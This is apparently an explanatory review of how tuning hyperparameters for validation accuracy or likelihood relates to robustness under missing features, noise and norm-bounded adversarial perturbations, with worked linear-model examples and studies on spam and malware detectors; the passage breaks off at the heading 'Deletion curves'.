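# Tuning hyperparameters for held-out accuracy or likelihood, and its effect on robustness to perturbed inputs

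## How hyperparameters are chosen, and what a perturbed input is

A hyperparameter is a setting of a training algorithm that people choose before or outside the fitting of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the strength of a penalty on large weights. To tune hyperparameters, practitioners usually train a model under each candidate setting and keep the setting whose model scores best on held-out data, which are data kept out of training. These data normally come from the same source as the training data, so the score measures performance on inputs similar to those the model was trained on.

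Deployed models also receive unfamiliar inputs. A sensor fails, a photograph comes out blurred, a customer phrases a question oddly, or an attacker edits a file until it gets past a filter. A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, and a model is robust to a kind of perturbation if it still answers correctly under it. One suspicion is that tuning for the best held-out score makes a model depend on few features of its input, so it fails when those features change.

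### The validation procedure

The standard procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the available examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. List candidate settings, from a fixed grid, at random, or with a method such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to pick the next candidate.
3. Train one model per setting on the training set.
4. Score each model on the validation set.
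5. Keep the setting with the best score. This is the metric-optimal setting, the best among those tried.
6. Score the winner on the test set, which has played no part in the choice.

If λ is the setting, D the training set, V the validation set and A(D, λ) the trained model, the procedure looks for the λ that minimises the error of A(D, λ) on V. Training and selection have to use different data because, as Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, minimising the training objective over weights and penalty strength together would always select the weakest available penalty, whatever the data. When examples are scarce, practitioners often use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into K parts, hold out each part in turn, and average the K scores.

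Franceschi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a classifier that Yogatama and colleagues tuned in 2015 to label product reviews as positive or negative. The model was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. It had seven hyperparameters, including the length of the word sequences used as features, the type of penalty on the weights, and the penalty's strength, which could range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty mainly shrinks the large ones. Anyone who chooses the strength of an L1 penalty by validation score therefore also unintentionally determines how many words the model uses.

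### Accuracy and held-out log-likelihood

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right. Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over the n held-out examples.

The highest possible log-likelihood is 0, reached when a model gives every correct answer a probability of 1. The table shows a hypothetical case with three validation examples and two possible labels, in which each model predicts the label it gives the higher probability. The middle columns show the probability each model gives the correct label.

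| Model | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 | −1.11 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 of 3 | −0.60 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B has a much worse likelihood, mostly because it was confidently wrong on the third example. C is right on every example but has a worse likelihood than A, because it gives the correct answers probabilities barely above one half. Tuning for accuracy would select C, while tuning for likelihood would select A, so the best setting depends on the metric. Both metrics are often used in the same pipeline. Accuracy is too hard to optimise directly, even for linear classifiers, so training usually minimises a smoother loss such as the negative log-likelihood, and accuracy is used only to select hyperparameters.

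### The noise in a validation score

A validation set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent examples as √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.95 points with 1,000. The tuned review classifier scored 91.56% and a bag-of-words convolutional network scored 91.58%, a gap of 0.02 points. Even with 10,000 test examples, the standard error of either score would be more than ten times that gap.

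The difference between two models' scores contains the noise of both. If each model's accuracy is near 90% and the scores come from separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and a gap has to exceed 2.6 points to pass the conventional 5% test. A smaller gap is enough for models tuned on the same validation set, because they tend to fail on the same hard examples and Miller's paired formula subtracts this shared noise. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' results, the gap needed falls to roughly 0.8 points with 1,000 examples and 0.26 with 10,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends the paired comparison, and treats the normal approximation behind these figures as sound above about 100 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) puts the threshold at a few hundred, and its plots for a 15-question mathematics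 test include some error bars of zero width and others that extend past the limits of 0 and 100%.

Picking the setting with the highest validation score tends to overestimate its true accuracy. Suppose twenty settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each is scored on its own random sample of 1,000 validation examples. The highest of the twenty scores will average about 91.8%, with the extra 1.8 points due to chance. Scoring every setting on the same validation set reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

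*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined how often luck in validation scores leads to a worse choice of setting. It re-analysed the search records of seven earlier benchmark studies, which included both validation and test scores on unaltered inputs. For each run, it measured how much worse the final choice did on test data than an earlier front-runner the search had discarded, as a share of the largest test improvement the search had achieved. About 60% of runs showed no such loss, and in 70% it was under a tenth. In about 10% the loss exceeded the whole improvement, so the chosen setting generalised worse than the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs where tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001. They also vary considerably between the source studies: one showed almost no loss, while two others showed some loss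 in over half their runs.

### The near-optimal set

If the best setting is often indistinguishable from others, it makes sense to study them together. The near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, contains every model, or every setting, whose held-out loss is within a stated margin m of the best, that is, all f with loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + m. (The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest setting within a margin of one standard error.) Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, credits the term to the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that one dataset often supports many different models with about the same minimum error. Rudin attributes this to noise in the outcomes, which makes complex models generalise poorly. People then turn to simpler classes, where a larger fraction of the models look about equally good. She adds that the effect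 may be weaker where the input almost determines the label, as in recognising a chair in a photograph.

These sets can be very large. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, enumerated sparse decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no tests. They scored each tree by its training loss plus a penalty for size, not by held-out loss. About 850,000 trees scored within 0.01 of the best on a dataset of criminal reoffending, and about 1.5 million scored within 0.02 on a bank marketing dataset. Whether the choice among such near-equal models affects robustness depends on how the inputs are changed.

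### Kinds of perturbation

Four kinds matter for the evidence on tuning.

- Missing features: some input values are absent, or a default such as zero or the average stands in for them.
- Random noise and corruption: sensor noise, blur, compression or typing errors alter the input without regard to the model's weaknesses.
- Norm-bounded worst-case changes: an adversary picks whichever change raises the model's loss most, within a size limit.
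- Rewording: a text changes its phrasing and keeps its meaning.

There is no natural way to measure the size of a rewording, because a one-letter edit can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Testers therefore have to produce paraphrases and check that the meaning is unchanged. For numerical inputs, a norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. The table shows the sizes of two changes to a four-feature input under four common norms.

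| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same, but it is usually called one. The left-hand change, a big change to two features, is smaller than the right-hand one under L0 and L1 but larger under L2 and L∞. An L∞ budget of 0.25 allows only the small change to every feature, while an L0 budget of 2 allows only the big change to two. A claim that a model is "robust to small perturbations" is therefore incomplete without a norm and a budget.

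### Standard risk and robust risk

Standard risk is the expected loss on clean inputs, E[loss(f(x), y)], and a validation score is an estimate of it. Robust risk is the expected loss when the worst change within the budget hits every input:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

The label y stays fixed when the input is perturbed. Robust risk is never lower than standard risk, because the adversary can always choose δ = 0. The corresponding accuracy measures are clean accuracy, the fraction of unperturbed inputs the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the fraction it gets right under every allowed perturbation. For example, a model might answer "yes" whenever a single number exceeds 0. If "yes" is correct for the four inputs 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2, its clean accuracy is three out of four. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can push 0.05 below zero, so its robust accuracy is two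 out of four.

For small decision trees, a program can check every possible change to the input and find the true worst case. For neural networks, testers usually use an attack that searches for a harmful change but may miss the worst one, so the measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value. When the perturbation is random noise, testers measure average performance over the noise instead of the worst case.

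### What a choice among near-equals can change

The usual procedure ranks settings only by estimated standard risk. Two settings can have the same estimate but differ widely in robust risk, and nothing in the procedure favours the more robust one. For each set of near-optimal trees, Hsu and colleagues built an attack against the best tree and tested the others on the same altered inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data tended to be more accurate on the altered inputs, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. A simple bound helps explain this result. On the altered inputs, another tree's accuracy can differ from the best tree's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two disagree.

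They repeated the test with ten image classifiers that had nearly equal accuracy on clean images, averaging 97.27%. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. It cut the targeted model's accuracy to 43.95%, while the other nine averaged 61.68% on the same images. Switching models after an attack recovered almost 18 points but still left accuracy about 36 points below the clean average.

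That gain is available only to someone who has several models and can switch between them, and it lasts only while the attacker targets a model that is not in use. When Hsu and colleagues attacked each tree individually on three datasets, flipping at most one yes-or-no feature per example, every tree but one lost at least 60 points of accuracy. Having more near-optimal trees to choose from would not have helped someone who had to deploy just one against that attack. *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, which shares three authors with that study, found that sets of near-optimal sparse trees almost always contained a model that matched or beat specialised methods on each of seven measures of trustworthiness. The two findings are compatible, since a tree can equal the specialised methods and still be easy to break. Variety also carries a privacy risk, as a reconstruction attack recovered more of the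 training data when Hsu and colleagues gave it more varied trees.

### Two claims in one suspicion

The suspicion about tuning combines two claims that need separate evidence. The concentration claim is that choosing hyperparameters for the best held-out accuracy or likelihood makes a model rely on fewer features than other reasonable settings would. A model relies on a feature to the extent that its output changes when the feature disappears or changes. The fragility claim is that a model that relies on few features fails more easily when its inputs change.

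A model that relies on few inputs is not necessarily fragile. Suppose tuning on validation data selects a strong L1 penalty, which leaves a medical model using only two of fifty laboratory values. If the laboratory always records those two, missing values among the other forty-eight don't affect the model's predictions, whereas a model that used all fifty would have missing inputs for almost every patient.

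Relying on a single input can make a model fragile even when tuning does not favor such reliance. Suppose a model receives readings from fifty noisy thermometers in the same room. A model that used only one would fail if that thermometer failed, but tuning on validation data would favor averaging all fifty, which cancels noise and predicts better.

An experiment that finds a metric-optimal model to be fragile therefore does not identify the cause. The model may rely on too few features, or it may rely on many, including a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in all the conditions where the model is used.

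## How weight spread across features determines robustness in linear models

A linear model with weights w gives an input x the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, and a linear classifier predicts the positive class when the score plus a constant b is above zero. If the features are on the same scale, the size of each weight shows how much the model relies on that feature. One can therefore exactly calculate the effect of spreading or concentrating the weights, which is rarely possible for a neural network.

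### The largest change within a budget

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change an adversary can make with a budget of ε depends on the norm that limits δ.

- Under an L1 budget, each unit of change to feature j moves the score by |wⱼ|. The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, which moves the score by ε · max|wⱼ|.
- Under an L∞ budget, the adversary can move every feature by ε at once, each in the harmful direction. The score moves by ε · Σ|wⱼ|.
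- Under an L2 budget, w·δ is at most the length of w times the length of δ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it reaches that limit when δ points the same way as w. The score moves by ε · √(Σwⱼ²).

All three are cases of one identity. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, as the largest value of w·z over every z whose norm is at most 1. Scaling z up to size ε gives

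max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of w·δ = ε‖w‖*.

The dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm, the dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. An adversary limited in the total change it can make across features (an L1 limit) is therefore most dangerous to a model with one very large weight. If the adversary can instead change every feature slightly (an L∞ limit), the most vulnerable models are those whose weights have a large sum of absolute values.

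If the label y is +1 or −1, the signed score y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation lowers this score by exactly ε‖w‖*, so an answer stays right under every allowed perturbation when its signed score exceeds that amount. If the loss falls as the signed score rises, the worst-case loss is the loss at y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) use this formula in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* to find the best robust classifiers for some simple data. The exact robust accuracy of a linear classifier on held-out data is the fraction of examples whose signed score is above ε‖w‖*, so testers can compute it without searching for an attack.

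Robustness depends on how large the worst change, ε‖w‖*, is relative to typical signed scores. Doubling w and b doubles both, so it doesn't change robustness.

Missing features need a separate calculation because the effect of removing a feature depends on its value. Setting feature j to zero changes the score by wⱼxⱼ. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006), the adversary may delete up to K features of each example. It does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest ywⱼxⱼ, which contribute most to the right answer.

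### Four copies of one feature

Suppose an input contains the same measurement s four times, so x = (s, s, s, s). A model with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a model with weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) both give a score of s. As long as the copies agree, the two models give the same answer with the same confidence, so no held-out metric can distinguish them, however large the validation set, even though their worst cases on perturbed inputs differ.

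| Norm of the budget ε | Largest change with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) | Largest change with weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | ε | ε/4 |
| L2 | ε | ε/2 |
| L∞ | ε | ε |

Suppose both models start with a score s of 0.5 and the correct answer is "yes". An adversary with an L2 budget of 0.8 can lower the concentrated model's score to −0.3, which is a wrong answer, but can lower the even model's score only to 0.1, which is still correct. With an L∞ budget of 0.8, the adversary can lower both scores to −0.3.

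Spreading weight evenly also helps when copies are missing. If each copy is independently missing 10% of the time and replaced with zero, the concentrated model loses the only copy it uses in 10% of cases. The even model loses all four copies in one case out of 10,000, and if any copy remains, its score still has the right sign.

These gains depend on the copies changing separately. If the instrument that produces s drifts before anyone copies its reading, all four values shift together, and the error affects the even model as much as the concentrated one.

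### Noise breaks the tie

Exact copies are unusual. More often, several features measure the same thing, each with its own error, like the fifty thermometers in one room. Let xⱼ = s + nⱼ, where the errors nⱼ are independent and each has variance σ². If a model's weights add up to 1, its score is s plus an error with variance σ² · Σwⱼ². This variance is σ² for the concentrated model and σ²/4 for the even one.

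Suppose s is +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when "no" is correct, and the errors are normally distributed with σ = 1. The concentrated model is then right 84.1% of the time and the even model 97.7%. This 13.6-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of a validation set of 1,000 examples, so tuning that can choose between the two will nearly always choose the even weights. The even model is more accurate here because the sum of its squared weights is smaller. A smaller sum also limits the damage under an L2 budget, so in this case the more accurate model is also more robust.

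The result changes when one feature is much more precise than the rest. If the first measurement has an error with standard deviation 0.2 and the other three still have 1, the most accurate weights are proportional to 1/variance, or 25 : 1 : 1 : 1. The first feature gets 89% of the weight. The error variance is about 0.036, against 0.19 for even weights, so even weights would be much less accurate on clean inputs. Here, tuning for a held-out metric selects a model that depends mainly on one feature and predicts badly if the instrument that measures it fails.

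When the thermometers all have the same error, the validation score is again the same however the weight is divided among them. For example, if a draught cools them all by the same amount, averaging their readings removes none of that error.

### Many weak features

Spreading weight across features can also make a model fragile. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

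With d = 10,000, η is 0.03 and a single weak feature gives the correct label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. Anyone tuning for clean accuracy would choose the average instead of the strong feature, because it is almost five percentage points more accurate.

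If an adversary can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, against the label, the mean of each weak feature can move from ηy to −ηy, and the accuracy of their average drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95%.

The metric-optimal choice fails because it relies on thousands of features, which is the opposite of the suspicion about tuning. This result is also specific to the L∞ budget. A shift of 0.06 on each of 10,000 features has an L2 size of 6. If the adversary had an L2 budget of 1.1 instead, the average would still be right 97.1% of the time, while the adversary could reverse the strong feature whenever it was correct.

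### The best weights for each budget

Dobriban and colleagues work out the most robust classifiers for a related model, in which every feature is normal. Given the label, feature j has mean yμⱼ and variance 1, independently of the others. On clean inputs the most accurate classifier has weights proportional to μ. If the two labels are equally common, the accuracy of a linear classifier under attack increases with

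(w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 length of the weights.

Under an L∞ budget, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, so a weight with the right sign adds |wⱼ| · (|μⱼ| − ε) to the numerator. If |μⱼ| is below ε, that amount is negative, because the adversary can subtract more than the feature contributes, and the best weight for the feature is zero. The remaining features get weights proportional to |μⱼ| − ε, with the sign of μⱼ. This operation, which moves every value towards zero by ε and stops at zero, is called soft-thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues prove that it gives the best L∞-robust linear classifier even when one label is more common. They also note that it agrees with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, since it discards the weak features.

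Under an L2 budget, by contrast, ‖w‖* equals ‖w‖₂, so the attack subtracts the same ε from the fraction whatever the weights are, and the best weights for clean inputs are also the best under attack. When the two labels are equally common, the classifier with the lowest standard risk also has the lowest L2 robust risk, even when non-linear classifiers are included. When one label is more common, the best threshold between "yes" and "no" moves as ε grows, and no classifier minimises both risks.

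For an L1 budget, ‖w‖* is the largest absolute weight. The classifier that optimizes the same fraction caps the largest weights at a common maximum absolute value and leaves the others proportional to μ.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical problem with one strong feature of mean 1.5 and 25 weak features of mean 0.3 each. The labels are equally common and each budget is 0.4. The last column shows accuracy when the strong feature is missing and replaced with zero.

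| Weights (strong; each weak) | Clean | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack | Strong feature missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs (1.5; 0.3) | 98.3% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 66.4% | 93.3% |
| Best for L1 (1.1; 0.3) | 98.2% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 59.8% | 93.3% |
| Best for L∞ (1.1; 0) | 93.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 50.0% |

Dropping the weak features lowers clean accuracy by five points and raises accuracy under the L∞ attack by 20 points. It also lowers accuracy under the L1 and L2 attacks by nine or ten points, and reduces the classifier to chance accuracy if the strong feature disappears. Capping the strong feature's weight barely changes clean accuracy, but it also barely improves accuracy under the L1 attack, because half of the evidence is already spread across 25 weak features.

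*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar division between L2 and L∞ attacks through a different calculation. For L2 attacks, it measures the average distance an input must move before a correct answer turns wrong. That distance depends on how well the weights line up with the difference between the class means, and having many zero weights does not in itself increase it. For L∞ attacks, it derives an upper limit on accuracy that is inversely proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so sparse weights can raise the limit. A sparse classifier's accuracy may still fall well below that limit, so a higher limit is weaker evidence of robustness than higher accuracy would be.

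### Penalties as protection

Designers usually control the weights through a penalty. The lasso adds an L1 penalty to linear regression, and ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The dual norm connects these penalties to perturbations.

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) considers a regression in which an adversary may disturb the training inputs, which form a table with one column per feature. The adversary may disturb every column at once, but the disturbance added to column i can have an L2 length of at most cᵢ. The aim is to find the weights with the smallest worst-case error.

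1. With weights w, the disturbed errors are (y − Xw) − Σwᵢδᵢ.
2. Their length is at most ‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σcᵢ|wᵢ|, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths.
3. The adversary can reach that limit by lining up every disturbance with the existing errors, so that all the effects add together.

The worst-case error is therefore ‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σcᵢ|wᵢ|, and minimising it is the lasso with a separate penalty strength cᵢ for each feature. The usual lasso squares the first term, which gives the same solutions at a different penalty strength. Each cᵢ is also the limit on the size of the disturbance to feature i. The proof offers a reason why the lasso sets some weights to zero, since a feature gets no weight if some disturbance within its limit would make it irrelevant.

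The matching penalty depends on how the adversary can divide the disturbance among the columns. When each column has its own limit, as under an L∞ budget, the adversary can disturb every column up to its limit at once, and the matching penalty is the L1 norm of the weights. When the columns share one L2 budget, the penalty is the L2 norm of the weights, as in ridge. Xu and colleagues show that for any symmetric norm on the sizes of the column disturbances, the penalty is the dual norm of the weights.

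Their companion paper gives a similar result for support vector machines (SVMs), which are classifiers trained with the hinge loss. This loss is zero when the signed score is at least 1 and increases linearly as the score falls below 1. If no linear classifier separates the training labels perfectly, training an SVM with penalty c‖w‖* is equivalent to training it without a penalty against an adversary who may disturb the training inputs by a total of at most c. With 1,000 examples and c = 10, the average disturbance is at most 0.01 per example. Robust risk is much more demanding because it allows a disturbance of size ε to every input. A penalised SVM is therefore robust in a precise sense, but possibly only to perturbations much smaller than the ones it will meet.

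These results show that picking a penalty strength by validation score also implicitly picks a perturbation budget, even though the score contains no information about the perturbations expected in use.

### Correlated features under lasso and ridge

In the four-copies example, the L1 penalty is the same for (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), because the absolute weights add up to 1 in both, so which solution the lasso returns depends on the software. Ridge spreads the weight evenly, because the squared weights add up to 1 for the first solution but only ¼ for the second.

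When features are similar but not identical, the lasso tends to keep the one that correlates slightly more with the outcome in the training sample. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the outcome. With a penalty strength of 0.3, the lasso gives them weights of 0.30 and 0, while ridge gives 0.29 and 0.23. If both models are refitted to a new sample in which the two correlations with the outcome are swapped, the lasso moves all of its weight to the other feature, while ridge only swaps 0.29 and 0.23.

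A validation score does little to distinguish a model that uses one feature from a model that uses both. Without a penalty, the better feature alone explains 36.0% of the variance in the outcome, and the two together explain 36.1%, so a search could easily pick either model by chance.

The lasso's jump from one feature to the other is an example of algorithmic instability. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes the loss on any possible input by only a small amount. For ridge, the upper bound on that change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the lasso has no such guarantee.

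Their proof starts with a training set in which every feature appears twice, then adds one example, with outcome 0, in which the first copies are all zero and the second copies are not. Putting all the weight on the first copies is an optimal solution, and it predicts the extra example perfectly. Without that example, putting all the weight on the second copies is also optimal, and the prediction for the extra example can then be as bad as the lasso's predictions ever get. More training data doesn't help, because the copies remain tied. A separate paper by the same researchers extends the result to any algorithm whose weights are sparse in a certain sense.

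One paper proves that the lasso is both robust and unstable, which is possible because the two results concern different changes to the data. Robustness here limits the harm from perturbed feature values, and stability limits the harm from removing a training example. The proof of instability relies on exact duplicate features and on a solver that returns the unfavorable solution, so it describes the worst case rather than a typical dataset. Still, near-duplicates are common, and a sparse model may depend on a particular feature only because of a few training examples.

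### The penalty that predicts best keeps too many features

The lasso's penalty strength directly controls how many features the model keeps, and tuning it for prediction can keep too many. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) studied a case in which one feature matters and the number of irrelevant candidates grows with the dataset. They proved that the penalty with the lowest expected prediction error selects the wrong set of features with a probability that approaches 1, because the model keeps irrelevant features alongside the relevant one. This is evidence against the idea that tuning for a held-out metric generally concentrates reliance on fewer features, since one would expect to see that effect in the lasso.

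When features are uncorrelated, the lasso soft-thresholds the ordinary least-squares estimate of each weight, moving it towards zero by a fixed amount t and stopping at zero. A large t removes the irrelevant features but, as a side effect of the penalty, also makes the relevant weight too small by t.

To see how the two errors trade off, suppose there is one relevant feature with a large weight and 100 irrelevant ones, and measure everything in standard errors of the estimates. The total squared error of the weights is lowest at t ≈ 1.95, where it is 6.1, but about five irrelevant features keep nonzero weights on average. A 95% chance of removing all the irrelevant features requires t ≈ 3.5, which raises the squared error to 13.3. Tuning for prediction therefore leaves about six features in the model, although only one is relevant.

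This counts against the concentration claim as a general rule, because the metric-optimal setting uses more features than a reasonable alternative would. But the surviving irrelevant features don't add redundancy, because they have no information about the outcome and so can't fill in for the relevant feature if it fails. Their small weights do add to the sum of absolute weights, which lets an L∞ adversary change the model's output slightly more.

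### Early experiments with deleted features

Spreading weight for robustness predates most research on attacks against neural networks. Globerson and Roweis gave the example of a spam filter that learns to rely on a word such as "hurricane", which may predict spam in the training data but be missing from later messages. They also gave the example of camera pixels that die over time. Their method, FDROP, trains a linear classifier against the deletion adversary described above. It minimises an L2 penalty plus the hinge loss after the adversary removes the K most helpful features from each training example.

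FDROP turns this into a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve efficiently. But the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, while an ordinary SVM needs only about as many variables as examples plus features.

In a synthetic test, each input had 20 features, and the rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and every other feature a weight of −2. Cross-validation chose the penalty strength for both FDROP, with K = 1, and an ordinary SVM. As the probability of deleting the first feature from test inputs increased, the SVM's error rate rose steadily, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

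The metric-optimal classifier clearly failed when it lost the feature it relied on most, but the experiment doesn't show that tuning caused this reliance. The first feature had the largest weight in the true rule, so any accurate classifier would have relied on it. The test also deleted that same feature, which was the failure FDROP was designed to handle.

The second experiment used 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits and covered 12 pairs of digits that were hard to separate with an SVM. It used 50 training images per digit, 200 images for tuning and 300 for testing, and was repeated 20 times. Training used complete images, and 0 to 150 pixels were removed from each test image. When FDROP's adversary could delete 50 pixels, it made a five look like a three and another digit look something like a seven, so the classifier had to use evidence beyond the most distinctive strokes.

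Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels from the tuning images in the same way as from the test images. They did this to be fair to the SVM, so that its penalty strength could be tuned for missing pixels. Whenever pixels were missing, then, the SVM being tested was not the one that performed best on clean tuning images. This makes the comparison a good test of the training method, but it reveals little about whether ordinary tuning leads to fragile classifiers.

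Deleting features at random during training is a simpler alternative. Globerson and Roweis decided against designing for random deletion because the real pattern of failures may be different. For linear regression, its effect is easy to calculate. If training blanks each feature with probability q and divides the surviving values by 1 − q, the average squared error on an example is

(y − w·x)² + (q / (1 − q)) · Σwⱼ²xⱼ².

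The second term is a ridge penalty that weighs each feature by its squared value. With q = 0.2 and four identical copies of s, the penalty is 0.25s² for the concentrated weights and about 0.06s² for the even ones, so random blanking spreads the weight. The deletion rate q works like the strength of a ridge penalty. Tuning q on complete inputs finds the rate that best limits overfitting, which may be lower than the rate at which features will fail.

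### Even weights in spam and malware detection

Researchers had suggested giving spam and malware filters more even weights so that an attacker would have to change more features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the dual norm to state when this advice is right. A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible makes changes that are limited in L1 norm, and the matching penalty is on the largest weight. When that penalty is strong enough, the weights tend to settle at the same small size. Someone who slightly blurs a whole image makes changes that are limited in L2 norm, and the matching penalty is the ordinary SVM one.

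The experiments compared SVMs with five penalties on two practical tasks. One was to detect spam using the 200 most informative words from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. The other was to detect malicious PDF files using counts of 114 keywords. Each run drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples and used half for training and half for testing. The results are averages over five runs. The attacker knew the classifier completely.

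The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more words or keywords, which fits the theory. Demontis and colleagues also proposed a compromise they called the octagonal penalty, which is (1 − ρ) times the sum of the absolute weights plus ρ times the largest absolute weight. It kept a reasonable level of security with far fewer non-zero weights, which matters on devices with little memory.

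In the PDF results, the octagonal SVM resisted the attack better than the ordinary SVM, even though its weights were less even. This is because the attacker could add keywords to a file but couldn't remove them without the risk of breaking it. Adding a keyword helps the attacker only if its weight counts towards "legitimate", so large weights in the other direction do no harm. A measure of evenness that treats all weights alike doesn't account for this difference, so it can be a poor guide to robustness.

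Tuning in these experiments didn't aim at accuracy alone. Cross-validation chose the settings with the highest value of

AUC + αE + βS,

where AUC measures how well the classifier ranks malicious examples above legitimate ones, E is the evenness of the weights and S is the share that equal zero. For spam, α was 0.2 and β was 0.1. A setting that raised evenness by 0.25 could therefore win even if it lowered AUC by almost 0.05, other things being equal. The ordinary SVM went through the same procedure. The experiment shows that the type of penalty matters a great deal under attack, but it can't show whether a classifier tuned only for AUC would have had the most uneven weights.

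In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) ran a larger practical test on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin runs on the phone and uses an ordinary linear SVM to classify each app by the presence or absence of features such as permissions, calls to sensitive functions and network addresses. The researchers designed a version with more evenly distributed weights and tested it against attackers with increasing knowledge of the system. They left out attacks that hide an app's code completely, for instance through encryption, because no weighting of the visible features could stop those.

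They report that the new detector withstood attacks better than the existing methods they tested, including others designed for security, and its detection rate without an attack was only slightly lower. A search that ranked detectors only by their detection rate without an attack would tend to reject it because of that slight difference.

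## Measuring redundancy and robustness to perturbation

Researchers have several ways to count the features a model depends on and several ways to score its failures on perturbed inputs. Two measures of the same property can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so conclusions about whether tuning makes a model rely on few features or makes it fragile depend partly on the measure used.

### The effective number of features

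Counting a linear model's non-zero weights gives a weight of 0.001 the same importance as a weight of 5. The effective number of features takes the sizes of the weights into account:

(Σ|wⱼ|)² / Σwⱼ².

When k features have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the formula gives k. In the table, each model's absolute weights add up to 1, so the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

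| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.25 | 4 |

The middle model uses all four features, but it relies so heavily on one that its effective number of features is just under 2. Multiplying every weight by the same amount doesn't change this number, but changing the units of one feature does. The features therefore need a common scale.

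By the dual-norm identity, the square root of the effective number equals the worst change in score under an L∞ budget divided by the worst change under an L2 budget of the same size. This ratio is 2 for the even weights. The effective number therefore measures a model's exposure to L∞ attacks relative to its exposure to L2 attacks, but not the size of either.

A high effective number doesn't imply input redundancy either. A model that predicts a bill by adding up four unrelated charges has four equal weights and an effective number of 4, but it gets the total wrong if any charge is missing. A classifier that averages four copies of one measurement also has an effective number of 4, but it can lose any three copies and still answer correctly. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to remove features and check whether the model's answers are still correct.

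### Deletion curves

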